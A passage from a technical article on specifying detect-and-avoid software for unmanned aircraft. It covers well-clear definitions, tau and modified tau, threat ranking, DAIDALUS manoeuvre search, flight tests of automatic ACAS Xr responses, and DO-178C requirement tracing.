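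In the Amazon team's simulated encounters, the drone had less than 1 km and 20 seconds between first detection and closest approach. Over 20 seconds, a 10-knot error in sideways speed produces a position error of 103 metres, while the drone could move only 30 metres from its route. The software treats an intruder slower than 3 metres per second as stationary, because at that speed the estimated direction of travel is mostly noise. Some of these apparent intruders may be objects on the ground, such as the tops of cell towers.

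No tracker removes all of this error, so a tracker should output an estimate of the error with each track. TCAS uses only the best estimate of each intruder's position and velocity, and withholds its advice when the track is highly uncertain. ACAS X instead uses a set of weighted possible states, and Katz and colleagues attribute part of its better performance to this. Ghatas and colleagues tested a simpler method for DAIDALUS, which does no tracking itself. They surrounded each intruder with "phantom" intruders whose positions and velocities differed from the estimate by set multiples of its standard error, and DAIDALUS had to avoid them all. The multiple was 1.5 for horizontal velocity and 0.5 for horizontal position. With the ADS-B error above, the velocity phantoms spread 690 feet to either side over 35 seconds.

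### Closest approach, tau and modified tau

With a track available, the system can predict the closest approach. As in the LLR for F3, its time comes from the intruder's relative position and velocity: $t_\text{CPA} = -(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v})/(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v})$. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the miss distance is then

$$d_\text{miss} = \lVert \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,t_\text{CPA} \rVert$$

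Well-clear definitions apply these formulas to horizontal motion only and treat altitude separately. If $t_\text{CPA}$ is negative, the closest approach has already happened.

TCAS and the standards derived from it use a simpler measure of urgency called tau, which is the horizontal range $r$ divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. With $\dot r$ as the rate of change of range (negative when the aircraft converge):

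$$\tau = -\frac{r}{\dot r}$$

Tau fails when an intruder is close but approaching slowly. An aircraft 600 feet away that closes at 1 knot has a tau of almost six minutes, yet a slight turn could bring it into collision within seconds. Modified tau corrects this by subtracting a protected distance $D$, known as DMOD:

$$\tau_\text{mod} = -\frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,\dot r} = \tau\left(1 - \frac{D^2}{r^2}\right) \quad \text{for } r > D$$

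At long range, modified tau almost equals tau. It falls to zero as the intruder reaches distance $D$ and stays at zero within that distance.

Published definitions of modified tau leave unclear what value to use when an aircraft is closer than $D$ but moving away. *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft*, by Cone, Wu and Lee, sets modified tau to infinity when the aircraft diverge and to zero when the range is less than $D$, so both rules apply. The formula in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, by Chen, Gill and colleagues, gives zero at any range up to $D$, whatever the direction of travel. Two programmers could therefore get opposite answers for a diverging aircraft 1,000 feet away. Testing the range first is safer because the intruder may turn back.

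### Well clear as a formula

A loss of well clear occurs when three conditions hold at the same time:

$$0 \le \tau_\text{mod} \le \tau^*_\text{mod}, \qquad \text{HMD} \le \text{HMD}^*, \qquad |h| \le h^*$$

HMD is the predicted horizontal miss distance, $h$ is the current difference in altitude, and the starred values are the thresholds. These are the current values for aircraft away from airports:

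| Case | HMD* and DMOD | Time threshold | h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large unmanned aircraft, cooperative intruder | 4,000 ft | 35 s | 450 ft |
| Large unmanned aircraft, non-cooperative intruder | 2,200 ft | 0 s | 450 ft |
| Small drone under F3442 (2023) | 2,000 ft | None | 250 ft |

The standards committee set DMOD equal to HMD* because unequal values give the volume a concave shape, which can make alerts switch on and off as an intruder crosses it. The committee chose a vertical threshold of 450 feet because crewed aircraft may legitimately pass 500 feet above or below one another, and a larger threshold would trigger alerts against them.

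The thresholds in the software should be larger than those in the definition. In both NASA studies, DAIDALUS multiplied HMD* by about 1.52, so it warned about predicted passes within 3,340 feet rather than the defined 2,200 feet. The buffer allows for turning intruders and sensor errors. A 10-knot error in sideways velocity over 35 seconds would use up about half of it.

### Four definitions for non-cooperative aircraft

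The 35-second, 4,000-foot definition is large because the committee wanted an unmanned aircraft to act before triggering an alert from the intruder's TCAS. Non-cooperative aircraft can't trigger such alerts, so NASA, Lincoln Laboratory and their partners compared four smaller definitions. The table's first columns come from NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019), the loss-of-well-clear ratios from Chen and colleagues, and the alert times from Cone and colleagues.

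| Definition | Radius and time | Losses that become NMACs | Range at which the manoeuvre must start | Loss-of-well-clear ratio | Average alert time, 4-mile sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,000 ft, 35 s | – | – | 0.12 | 48.0 s |
| DWC1 | 2,000 ft, 15 s | 5% | 1.8 nmi | 0.10 | 51.9 s |
| DWC2 | 2,200 ft, 0 s | 5% | 1.9 nmi | 0.09 | 57.5 s |
| DWC3 | 1,500 ft, 15 s | 6.9% | 1.6 nmi | 0.12 | 49.3 s |
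| DWC4 | 2,500 ft, 25 s | 3.7% | 2.3 nmi | 0.12 | 49.4 s |

(Chen and colleagues describe the percentages as the chance that two aircraft violate well clear when neither has a DAA system. That can't be right, because a larger volume would then have a higher percentage. The briefing's label, the probability of an NMAC given a loss of well clear, fits the numbers.)

Chen and colleagues simulated a million encounters for slow unmanned aircraft (40 to 100 knots) and another million for a group that included faster ones. DAIDALUS provided the guidance. The modelled pilot took 5 seconds to respond, 11 to consult a controller (skipped for urgent alerts) and 3 to enter the command. For the slow aircraft, NMAC risk ratios did not differ significantly among the five definitions, even though the original volume is much larger. Most of the remaining risk came from aircraft that turned or changed height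 late in the encounter, and a larger volume can't warn of a manoeuvre before it begins.

The time term did, however, increase the range the sensor needed, because a time threshold moves the boundary of the volume outwards as closing speed rises. For a 200-knot ownship and a 170-knot intruder meeting head-on, the original definition puts the boundary at 3.7 nautical miles and DWC1 puts it at 1.6, while DWC2 keeps it at 0.36. If the pilot needs 25 seconds of warning before the boundary, the sensor must detect the intruder at about 6.3 nautical miles under the original definition, 4.2 under DWC1 and 2.9 under DWC2.

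Cone and colleagues confirmed the effect with 94,093 encounters based on recorded flights. The standard required an average of 55 seconds between the first alert that calls for a manoeuvre and the loss of well clear. Only DWC2 met this requirement with a 4-mile sensor. When Chen and colleagues cut the slow aircraft's sensor range to 2 miles, NMAC risk rose sharply under DWC4 and the original definition, because the intruder was sometimes already inside the volume when the sensor first detected it. RTCA's SC-228 committee chose DWC2.

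The case for DWC2 is strong on sensor range but weaker on alert time. Alert time is measured up to the loss of well clear, which happens later when the volume is smaller, so some of DWC2's extra seconds come from this later endpoint. The result that safety was unaffected also assumes perfect sensor data. For slow aircraft with the original radar's field of view, Chen and colleagues found an NMAC ratio of 0.15, and they cite a MITRE study that included sensor errors and found 0.22 for a similar class.

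### Ranking two intruders

NASA's F4 ranks every threat by how soon it will enter a "hockey puck" of airspace around the ownship. NASA left open the size of the puck, which can change the ranking, and the time allowed for classifying and ranking threats.

Suppose intruder A is 0.2 nautical miles away (1,215 feet) and closing at 10 knots, and intruder B is 3 miles away and closing at 400 knots. Both are heading straight for the ownship at its altitude.

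| Measure | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 72 s | 27 s | B |
| Modified tau, 500 ft | 60 s | 27 s | B |
| Modified tau, 2,200 ft | 0 s | 27 s | A |
| Modified tau, 4,000 ft | 0 s | 26 s | A |
| Time to enter a 4,000 ft circle | 0 s | 21 s | A |

The order changes when the protected distance reaches about 960 feet. A designer who uses the NMAC radius puts B first, while one who uses either well-clear radius for large unmanned aircraft puts A first. Both could claim to meet NASA's guideline. The measure in the last row is closest to NASA's wording, and its value for B differs from modified tau by almost five seconds, so the requirement must specify the formula as well as the distance.

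There is good reason to put A first, because if it is flying alongside at 100 knots and turns towards the ownship at 3 degrees per second, it can cause an NMAC in about 13 seconds, before B arrives. *Cooperative Sense and Avoid for UAVs using Secondary Radar* (2023) applies the same reasoning and classes any aircraft inside a safety radius as high-risk, whatever its speed or direction. But B will collide in 27 seconds if no one acts, and a system that dealt with A first and B afterwards could run out of time. Modified tau is better for ordering the list, provided the system doesn't wait to resolve the first threat before acting on the second.

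### Cases the ranking requirement must settle

Modified tau produces many ties, because every aircraft inside the protected distance has a value of zero. If that distance is 4,000 feet, an intruder 1,215 feet away ties with one 3,900 feet away. The requirement needs a second criterion, such as predicted miss distance, and then a third, such as current range. A final tie-break must always give the same answer for the same inputs, or a tester can't predict the result. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) describes how DAIDALUS and DO-386 use aircraft addresses to decide which of two equally equipped aircraft has priority. An address could also break a tie between threats, but non-cooperative aircraft don't transmit one. The tracker's track number would work instead, as long as an intruder keeps its number after a brief dropout.

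A programming error can put diverging traffic at the top of the threat ranking. When range is increasing, the formula for tau gives a negative number, so a routine that sorts from smallest to largest puts the departing aircraft first. When range is constant, the formula divides by zero. The requirement should specify a value for tau in both cases and keep the aircraft on the list of tracks, because it becomes relevant again if the ownship turns towards it.

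Some transponders don't report altitude, and a radar's estimate may be too rough to use. In many programming languages, any comparison with an invalid number is false, so an intruder without a valid altitude would fail the test $|h| \le h^*$ and never count as a threat. The cautious choice is to assume that the intruder is at the ownship's altitude, although this causes nuisance alerts about aircraft passing far above or below.

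In *SC-228 Defining the Collision Avoidance Region for DAA Systems*, Thipphavong, Cone and colleagues (2016) found a similar fault in a proposed rule. The rule was meant to stop an unmanned aircraft from recommending climbs or descents that might conflict with the intruder's TCAS. It required both a small vertical separation at closest approach and a short vertical tau, which is the altitude difference divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. When both aircraft fly level, that rate is zero and vertical tau is undefined, so the rule didn't apply. The study simulated 343,100 encounters in which TCAS told the intruder's pilot to manoeuvre. The rule never took effect in 16.5% of them and took effect too late in another 6.2%. Replacing "and" with "or" between the two vertical conditions eliminated both failures.

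Even with valid data, the order may flip from one update to the next. An error of 5 knots in closing speed changes B's tau by less than half a second, but it can put A's anywhere from 48 to 144 seconds. If each flip changes the recommended manoeuvre, the ownship may turn one way and then the other. In an encounter with a single intruder, Chen and colleagues saw the guidance reverse several times. The pilot's responses lagged behind, and the encounter ended in an NMAC. A common remedy is to change the order only when another aircraft has ranked first by a set margin for a set number of updates, with an exception for an aircraft that is suddenly very close. This logic needs an explicit requirement because the avoidance software may not include it. DAIDALUS, for example, keeps no memory between updates and applies no delay to its output.

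A better ranking can't settle the last case. Suppose B approaches head-on, 27 seconds away, and a third aircraft, C, approaches from the right, 40 seconds away. B ranks first on time, and the usual response is a right turn, which could take the ownship into C's path. An aircraft flying parallel on the right could also block the turn, but it would never appear in F4's list because it isn't a threat. The requirement should therefore have F4 send every threat to the next function, and the tracker send every other aircraft it holds, so that the next function can choose a manoeuvre that is safe against all of them.

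## Specifying manoeuvres flown without a pilot

NASA's F5 requires the system to "determine an avoidance maneuver that prevents a collision". A tester can't check that, because no manoeuvre prevents every collision if the intruder can also turn. A requirement that engineers can implement states a predicted separation, how far ahead the prediction runs and what it assumes about the intruder. It also covers every aircraft nearby. NASA's more detailed guideline requires only a feasible manoeuvre against "the most immediate threat", so a turn away from one aircraft into another would comply, though a separate guideline limits how often that may happen.

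The table shows what F5 might become for a 150-knot unmanned aircraft. The separation comes from the well-clear definition for non-cooperative intruders, and the other values are illustrative.

| Subject | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Aim | Keep every tracked aircraft 2,200 feet away horizontally or 450 feet vertically for the next 60 seconds, assuming that it flies straight |
| Admissible manoeuvres | One turn, or one climb or descent, but not both together |
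| Aircraft limits | Turn at 3 degrees per second, and climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute |
| Right of way | Among manoeuvres that meet the aim, prefer a right turn against head-on traffic |
| TCAS | Exclude climbs and descents when they could conflict with an advisory from the intruder's TCAS |
| Terrain and airspace | Exclude any path that passes within 500 feet of the ground or leaves the approved airspace |
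| Reversal | Reverse only if the present manoeuvre no longer meets the aim and the opposite one does |
| Ending | End when the next course also meets the aim, on three updates in a row |

These requirements will sometimes conflict, so whoever writes them has to decide which takes priority. Terrain clearance should be an absolute limit, because hitting the ground is no better than hitting an aircraft. Right of way works better as a preference, since an absolute duty to turn right could forbid the only safe turn.

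### Aircraft limits, terrain and TCAS

Avoidance software must be configured with its aircraft's performance limits. By default, the 2015 version of DAIDALUS allows speeds from 0 to 700 knots and climbs of up to 5,000 feet per minute. If a developer kept those values for the slow aircraft in the Lincoln Laboratory simulations, the software could base its manoeuvres on a climb rate ten times what the aircraft can achieve. The limits also change with weight and altitude, so a fixed value for each limit must suit the worst case.

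Terrain matters most for low flight. The 20 kg delivery drone cruises at 300 feet, and the proposed Part 108 would limit it to 400. If a crop duster approaches at the same height, the drone would have to climb to 550 feet or descend to 50 to achieve F3442's vertical separation of 250 feet. Climbing to the ceiling gains only 100 feet, which is the vertical boundary of an NMAC. The drone therefore has to turn, unless its requirements allow it to exceed the ceiling in an emergency.

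*Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes an earlier simulation of ACAS Xr, the ACAS X variant for helicopters and similar aircraft. Pilots in that simulation failed to comply with as many as 40% of its advisories, most often because of nearby terrain. An autopilot would not reject an advisory for that reason, so the software must check for terrain. DAIDALUS accepts a minimum altitude, which is enough over flat country but not in a valley.

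Coordination with TCAS depends on what the ownship carries. All ACAS X variants coordinate their manoeuvres with other collision avoidance systems, as Aviation Today (2017) explains. An ownship whose equipment only keeps it well clear can't do that. If it climbs just as the intruder's TCAS tells its pilot to climb, the two manoeuvres cancel out. The rule against conflicting climbs and descents, in the corrected form that the US standards committee adopted, therefore applies to such equipment throughout this region:

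$$0 \le \tau_\text{mod} < 50\text{ s} \quad\text{and}\quad (0 \le \tau_v < 50\text{ s} \;\text{ or }\; |h| < 800\text{ ft})$$

Here $\tau_v$ is vertical tau, and modified tau uses a DMOD of 1.1 nautical miles. Thipphavong and colleagues took the largest values in TCAS and added 15 seconds for the responses of the pilot and the altitude tracker. They made the region deliberately large. In 71% of the simulated encounters that entered it, the intruder's TCAS never issued an advisory, so the ownship would have lost its vertical options unnecessarily. The simulations used an even grid of geometries, so this percentage doesn't predict how often that would happen in real traffic. An ownship with this restriction must be able to resolve these encounters by turning.

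### How DAIDALUS searches for a manoeuvre

DAIDALUS consists of explicit rules, which an engineer can compare with a requirement one by one. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues (2015), in *DAIDALUS*, describe how it searches for safe headings:

1. Take the ownship and one intruder, and assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed.
2. Simulate a right turn by the ownship at the configured rate, in steps of one degree.
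3. At each step, check whether the aircraft have already lost well clear. If so, mark this heading and all those further right as unsafe, because the ownship would have to turn through this point to reach them.
4. Otherwise, suppose that the ownship stops turning here and flies straight for the rest of the look-ahead time. If that leads to a loss of well clear, mark this step as unsafe.
5. Do the same to the left, and then for every other intruder. A heading is free only if no intruder makes it unsafe.

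Separate searches cover ground speed and vertical speed, and version 2 adds altitude. The results are "bands", ranges of values that the pilot's display can colour as safe or unsafe. Each search varies one quantity and holds the others constant. A heading and a climb rate that are each safe alone may therefore not be safe together, so the example requirement forbids combining them.

The paper's printed pseudocode needs correcting before anyone implements it. It advances to the next heading only after finding a conflict, but the simulated turn continues either way. If the first 20 degrees of a right turn were safe and the next 20 were not, the pseudocode would mark the first 20 as unsafe. This contradicts both the paper's description of the algorithm and the property that NASA proved about it, so developers should check any implementation against both.

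An autopilot needs a single value rather than the set of bands a pilot can choose from. According to NASA's documentation for version 2, the software normally recommends the free value closest to the aircraft's present velocity. This criterion is purely geometric, so the designer has to add the right-of-way rule's preference for turning right to avoid head-on traffic. Otherwise, the software would choose a 20-degree left turn over a 30-degree right turn.

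If no heading is free, DAIDALUS switches to recovery. It looks for the earliest time by which some heading can restore well clear, while keeping a smaller minimum distance from every intruder until then. If no heading achieves this, version 2 shrinks the minimum distance by a set factor and tries again. With a starting distance of 2,000 feet and a factor of 0.8, six reductions bring it to about 524 feet. Once the distance reaches the size of an NMAC, DAIDALUS stops and reports that no recovery exists.

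A remote pilot would still try something at that point, but an automatic system needs a requirement that specifies what to do, such as flying the manoeuvre with the largest predicted miss distance or handing over to a separate collision avoidance system.

### A turn away from one aircraft towards another

Suppose the ownship flies north at 150 knots and turns at 3 degrees per second when it manoeuvres. Intruder B approaches head-on at the same speed and altitude, 2.5 nautical miles away, and will hit it in 30 seconds. Aircraft C flies north at the same speed and altitude, 0.8 miles to the right. C isn't a threat, because its distance from the ownship never changes. Neither B nor C has a transponder, so the ownship must stay 2,200 feet from each.

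For a turn of $\theta$ (in radians) at turn radius $r$, the ownship misses B by

$$d = (2.5 - r\theta)\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

The radius is 0.80 miles. In one-degree steps, $d$ reaches 2,200 feet at 19 degrees. The table gives each option's result with a 60-second look-ahead.

| Manoeuvre | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|
| Continue straight | Collision in 30 s | Well clear |
| Turn right 19 degrees | Well clear | Loss of well clear in 36 s |
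| Turn left 19 degrees | Well clear | Well clear |
| Climb at 1,050 feet per minute | Well clear | Well clear |

A system that considered only the ranked threats would turn right, as the rules of the air suggest, and create a conflict with C. DAIDALUS marks every right turn as unsafe because small ones would conflict with B and those beyond about 10 degrees would conflict with C, so it would recommend the left turn. The climb also works if the ownship can reach that rate at once. At 500 feet per minute, the ownship would gain only about 210 feet before B came within 2,200 feet, which is enough to prevent an NMAC but not to remain well clear.

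The left turn has a serious weakness. If B's pilot sees the ownship and turns right, as the rule requires, both aircraft turn west. If they turn at the same time and by the same amount, they remain on a collision course. DAIDALUS can't predict this because it assumes that traffic doesn't manoeuvre.

The ownship could do better by turning right by 19 degrees and turning back as soon as B has passed. This would keep both aircraft just over 2,200 feet away and comply with the rule. DAIDALUS's search doesn't find this manoeuvre because it assumes the ownship holds each new heading to the end of the look-ahead time, and so rejects the right turn. A designer who wants such two-stage manoeuvres has to specify them, and should first add some margin for tracking errors.

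### Reversing and ending a manoeuvre

If B does turn west, the ownship has to change its plan. NASA's guideline requires the system to revise its recommendation when other aircraft manoeuvre, but it doesn't limit how often. Each revision takes time, since the aircraft must first undo the previous turn or climb.

Version 2 of DAIDALUS has optional settings that keep its output steady from one update to the next. Integrators can lose this benefit if their program requests guidance before it has supplied data on all the aircraft for that update, because DAIDALUS may then clear the stored history.

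If the software ends an avoidance turn as soon as the present heading is safe, the aircraft may turn back towards its route and into the same intruder. The software should therefore also check that the heading the aircraft will fly next is safe with respect to every tracked aircraft. This check needs no new logic because the bands already cover that heading.

### From advising a pilot to acting alone

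Access 5 listed four possible roles for the pilot in choosing a manoeuvre: deciding unaided, deciding with information from the software, relying entirely on the software's choice, or having no part in the decision. It excluded the last, and in the other three the pilot still entered the command. If the data link failed, the aircraft could still detect an intruder and calculate an escape manoeuvre, but the pilot could not send the command to fly it.

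A useful intermediate arrangement gives the pilot a limited time to act before the software does. DAIDALUS can supply the deadline for a manoeuvre, since it calculates the last moment at which one can still prevent a loss of well clear. In the example above, the ownship must begin its turn within about 11 seconds to stay 2,200 feet from B. The pilots modelled by Lincoln Laboratory took eight seconds on average, and a satellite link with one second of delay each way would add two, so the average pilot would succeed with about a second to spare and many others would be too late. A requirement could have the software start the turn three seconds before the deadline unless the pilot has already commanded a manoeuvre that meets the aim. However, DAIDALUS calculates the deadline for one intruder at a time, so a second aircraft may bring the true deadline forward.

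Removing the pilot from F6 adds at least five groups of requirements. The first concerns authority over the autopilot. Avoidance commands must override the planned route but not the protections that keep the aircraft from stalling. The interface must also handle abnormal values. DAIDALUS returns an invalid number as its recommended heading when it has no conflict to solve, and infinity when no manoeuvre exists in the requested direction. A display can leave these values blank, but an autopilot needs a rule for each, as well as a rule for what to do if updates stop halfway through a turn.

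A lost link requires its own rule for when the aircraft may act alone. If the aircraft waits 30 seconds to confirm the loss, an encounter like the one with B will be over before the aircraft has authority to act. It is simpler to give the aircraft permanent authority to act at the deadline, with or without a link. Avoidance manoeuvres must also override the lost-link flight plan, which the aircraft should resume afterwards.

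Override is the most contested of the five. Experience with airliners favours automation. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR JU, reports that pilots often do not respond to TCAS advisories exactly as the system's design assumes, which reduces its benefit. It proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot and notes that some Airbus aircraft already have this connection. But an airline pilot can look outside and cancel a bad manoeuvre, whereas a remote pilot usually sees only the tracks that the software used and so has little basis for overruling it. Override makes most sense where the pilot has independent information, such as a controller's warning or a camera view. The requirements should also state whether an override lasts for one manoeuvre or until the pilot restores automatic control.

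The same limits on false manoeuvres are stricter in practice without a pilot. The Access 5 rates for unnecessary evasion count advisories, some of which a pilot could ignore, but an aircraft without a pilot flies every one. Automation can partly compensate, because a system that responds faster can wait longer before acting. SESAR JU's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) found operational benefits from combining a shorter response delay with later TCAS advisories. A designer can also cap the size and duration of any single manoeuvre, provided that the cap does not prevent a necessary escape.

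The last addition is the return to route, which Access 5 left to the pilot. The software has to choose a path back, check it against traffic and terrain, and confirm that enough fuel or battery charge remains. If the aircraft is under air traffic control, a person or an automated system must also tell the controller about the deviation.

### Flight tests of automatic manoeuvres

Published standards only partly cover automatic execution, and DO-386, the ACAS Xu standard, omits it. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA's June 2019 simulation of ACAS Xu, which measured how well remote pilots complied with climb, turn and combined advisories, so pilots were still part of the system under test.

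In October 2023, NASA and Sikorsky tested ACAS Xr by flying a modified S-76B helicopter against a second helicopter that broadcast its position by ADS-B, with pilots on board both. They planned 33 encounters, about a dozen of them with automatic responses to advisories. NASA's software had one second to turn each advisory into a flight path and send it to the flight computer. The pilot could take over by pressing a button or moving the controls. When ACAS Xr reported that the conflict was over, the software returned the helicopter to straight and level flight, but not to its route.

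The software met its one-second limit consistently, no pilot overrode an advisory, and no NMAC occurred. The details are less reassuring:

- In one encounter, ACAS Xr cancelled the turn in a combined advisory, but the helicopter kept turning until the pilot noticed. The team quickly identified a fix.
- In another, the system turned the helicopter through 122 degrees, in the same direction as the intruder was flying.
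- Twice, an advisory changed from a climb to level flight and back to a climb within seconds, before the pilots thought they had enough separation.
- The test conductor stopped one head-on encounter after ACAS Xr ordered level flight while the intruder was still descending towards the helicopter.

The pilot's absence would have mattered most in the first case. The tests therefore support connecting ACAS Xr to an autopilot, but so far only under supervision. They were also flown in favourable conditions, with good weather, one intruder with a known position, and at least 1,500 feet of altitude. Automatic mode was unavailable in the encounters at 20 knots because the software couldn't reliably fly its paths at that speed. Pilots also took longest to respond in those encounters, averaging about seven seconds instead of two.

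Faster responses would also help near airports. ACAS Xr uses a smaller well-clear volume there, 1,500 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically with no time threshold, and gives no turn advisories against traffic near the runway. The pilots who tried this mode said the later advisories left them no buffer for a slow or incorrect response.

Reliable Robotics, a company that converts Cessna Caravans for remote piloting, tested ACAS Xr under more difficult conditions in 2025 under an FAA contract. Its aircraft flew 56 encounters around an airport in Hollister, California. A remote pilot was in control for 36 of them and completed a survey afterwards, judging that alerts or guidance were necessary in 31. The system gave appropriate guidance in 21 of those (68%) and responded too late in eight (26%). It gave no guidance in four, and in one encounter the guidance pointed towards terrain.

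The company suspects the tracks more than the avoidance logic. Most of the tracks came from a prototype unit that interrogates older transponders, and they had errors of thousands of feet in range and hundreds of feet in altitude. The same logic had worked well in the laboratory with simulated tracks. Automatic execution would have made the results worse, because the autopilot would have flown whatever guidance the bad tracks produced. A requirement for automatic manoeuvres should therefore set a minimum track quality and specify what the aircraft does about an intruder whose track falls below it.

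The remote pilot was not a dependable safeguard either. The display had no symbol for intruders whose direction was unknown, and most intruders were of this kind. The data link also sometimes dropped out for a few seconds, which made traffic disappear from the screen. On average, the link delivered 91.6% of its messages, below the 98.2% the company had calculated it needed.

AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that the programme confirmed that ACAS X behaves differently near airports. The 2025 flights also revealed that the supplier had not implemented the airport mode for tracks from older transponders. Laboratory tests had missed this because they used only ADS-B and ground radar tracks.

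Most detection technology available for small drones leaves the avoidance manoeuvre to the operator, according to GAO, although some drones have software that performs it automatically. Reliable Robotics has flown a Caravan with nobody on board, but as of September 2025 it had not yet applied to certify an uncrewed one, partly because key technologies still lacked validation.

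## Breaking requirements down and tracing them to code

A programmer told to "keep every tracked aircraft 2,200 feet away" would still have to choose formulas and units and decide how to handle bad data. A mistake in any of these choices could cause a collision. DO-178C requires developers to write the choices down as high-level and low-level requirements (HLRs and LLRs), check them and link them to the code. Aniculaesei found that the international drone standards have no scheme for tracing safety objectives to software, so a drone applicant who needs one has to borrow it from a standard such as DO-178C.

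The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with the airworthiness rules for software, but allows others. An applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned assurance level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) also allows alternatives if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves them.

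### What the standard requires at each step

The table lists the main objectives for requirements and code, with the least strict assurance level at which each applies. Each objective also applies at stricter levels.

| Objective | HLRs | LLRs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the level above | D | C | C |
| Is accurate and consistent | D | C | C |
| Traces to the level above | D | C | C |
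| Follows the project's own standards | C | C | C |
| Uses accurate algorithms | C | C | – |
| Is verifiable | C | B | B |
| Is compatible with the target computer | B | B | – |

A requirement complies if it satisfies its parent requirement, and it is verifiable if a test or analysis can show whether the product meets it. The objective on algorithms specifically mentions discontinuities. Modified tau, which is used in threat ranking, has one at the moment an intruder stops closing. At level B, someone other than the author must check compliance, accuracy and algorithms, but the author may check the trace links without a second reviewer.

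These objectives leave gaps. In *Explicate '78*, written for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the unstated argument behind DO-178C. They found that the standard never defines "accuracy" and that no objective directly requires a developer to show that the HLRs or LLRs are complete. Neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why meeting the objectives is enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why.

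The argument also depends on work outside the standard. Holloway explains in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that DO-178C treats correct software as safe software. That holds only if the requirements given to the software are valid and already include everything needed for safety. The safety assessment has to establish this, and it can't do so for behaviour the assessors have never seen, so developers must send derived requirements back to them.

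### Reading the links down and up

A reviewer can find omissions by following the links down from a requirement to whatever implements it. If an HLR covers intruders without a valid altitude but no LLR below it mentions altitude, nobody has designed that behaviour.

Tracing code up to requirements reveals behaviour that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer wants to remove false tracks caused by road traffic during trials and adds a line that ignores anything slower than 40 knots. Every test still passes because none includes a slow aircraft. But the line doesn't trace to any LLR, and a reviewer who asks for one will discover that the software ignores hovering helicopters.

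A trace link records only that someone considered two statements related. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, every high-level requirement (HLR) already had a link to a system requirement when the team checked the set with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy found a problem that the links could not have revealed. In one case, the software identified a threat but made no manoeuvre against it. The team rewrote two HLRs and added two derived ones.

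To show that a parent requirement is satisfied, a reviewer has to read all its child requirements together. The FAA's *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (2009) gives the rule that, in every possible state, the requirements must assign exactly one value to each output. Its example is the thermostat of an incubator for infants. One requirement turns the heater on below the lower temperature limit, and another turns it off above the upper limit. Neither covers temperatures between the limits, start-up or a failed thermostat, so the handbook adds three more requirements. One of these leaves the heater unchanged at or between the limits. If someone then changed "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the requirement for turning the heater on, the requirements would conflict at exactly the lower limit, where one would turn the heater on and another would leave it unchanged.

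### A model chain for threat ranking

The following chain of requirements is for a large unmanned aircraft with a sensor range of 8 nautical miles and a tracker that can follow 35 aircraft at once. Apart from the 2,200-foot well-clear distance, the values are illustrative. The system requirement (SR-1) passes to the software unchanged.

| Requirement | Parent | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SR-1 | Operational need | At every sensor update, the system shall rank all threats, most urgent first, within 50 milliseconds |
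| HLR-1 | SR-1 | For each threat with valid data, the software shall calculate modified tau from horizontal motion, with a protected distance of 2,200 feet |
| HLR-2 | SR-1 | Within 50 milliseconds of receiving the threats, the software shall list each one once, and order those with valid data by modified tau, smallest first, with the nearer aircraft first in a tie |
| HLR-3 | None (derived) | The software shall place threats with an invalid position or velocity ahead of all others and mark them as faulty |

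For each threat, the tracker supplies a relative position (*x* north and *y* east, in feet), a relative velocity (*u* north and *v* east, in feet per second), a validity flag and a unique track number. The LLRs specify how to calculate the modified tau *T* in seconds and the squared range *q* in square feet from these inputs.

| Requirement | Parent | Text |
|---|---|---|
| LLR-1 | HLR-3 | If the validity flag is false, if *x* or *y* is not a number from −60,000 to 60,000 feet, or if *u* or *v* is not a number from −2,000 to 2,000 feet per second, set *T* = 0, *q* = −1 and the fault mark. Otherwise, clear the fault mark and apply LLR-2 |
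| LLR-2 | HLR-1 | Set *q* = *x*² + *y*² and *s* = *xu* + *yv*, with *D* = 2,200 feet. If *q* ≤ *D*², set *T* = 0. Otherwise, if *q* − *D*² ≥ −600*s*, set *T* = 600. Otherwise, set *T* = (*q* − *D*²)/(−*s*). *T* shall be within 0.01 seconds of the exact value |
| LLR-3 | HLR-2, HLR-3 | Sort the threats by *T*, then *q*, then track number, smallest first, comparing the stored values exactly. For up to 35 threats, finish within 20 milliseconds of receiving them |

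The quantity *s* equals the range multiplied by its rate of change, so LLR-2 gives modified tau without a square root. It also can't divide by zero, because the software divides only when *s* is negative. If an intruder is staying at a constant distance or moving away, the software assigns 600 seconds unless the intruder is already within 2,200 feet. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends identifying foreseeable errors, such as division by zero or overflow, and specifying the protection in the requirements instead of relying on code review to catch them.

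LLR-1 sets *q* = −1 for a faulty track because a valid aircraft directly overhead has *T* = 0 and *q* = 0. If LLR-1 used 0 instead, the two tracks would tie, and LLR-3 would place the valid aircraft first whenever it had the lower track number, which contradicts HLR-3. The trace links would be the same with either value, so a reviewer could find the error only by working through LLR-1 and LLR-3 together.

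LLR-3 compares exact values because treating times within 0.1 seconds of each other as equal doesn't give a consistent order. For example, 10.00 seconds would tie with 10.08, and 10.08 with 10.16, yet 10.00 would rank ahead of 10.16. Different sorting routines could then put the same values in different orders.

### Four questions to ask of any LLR

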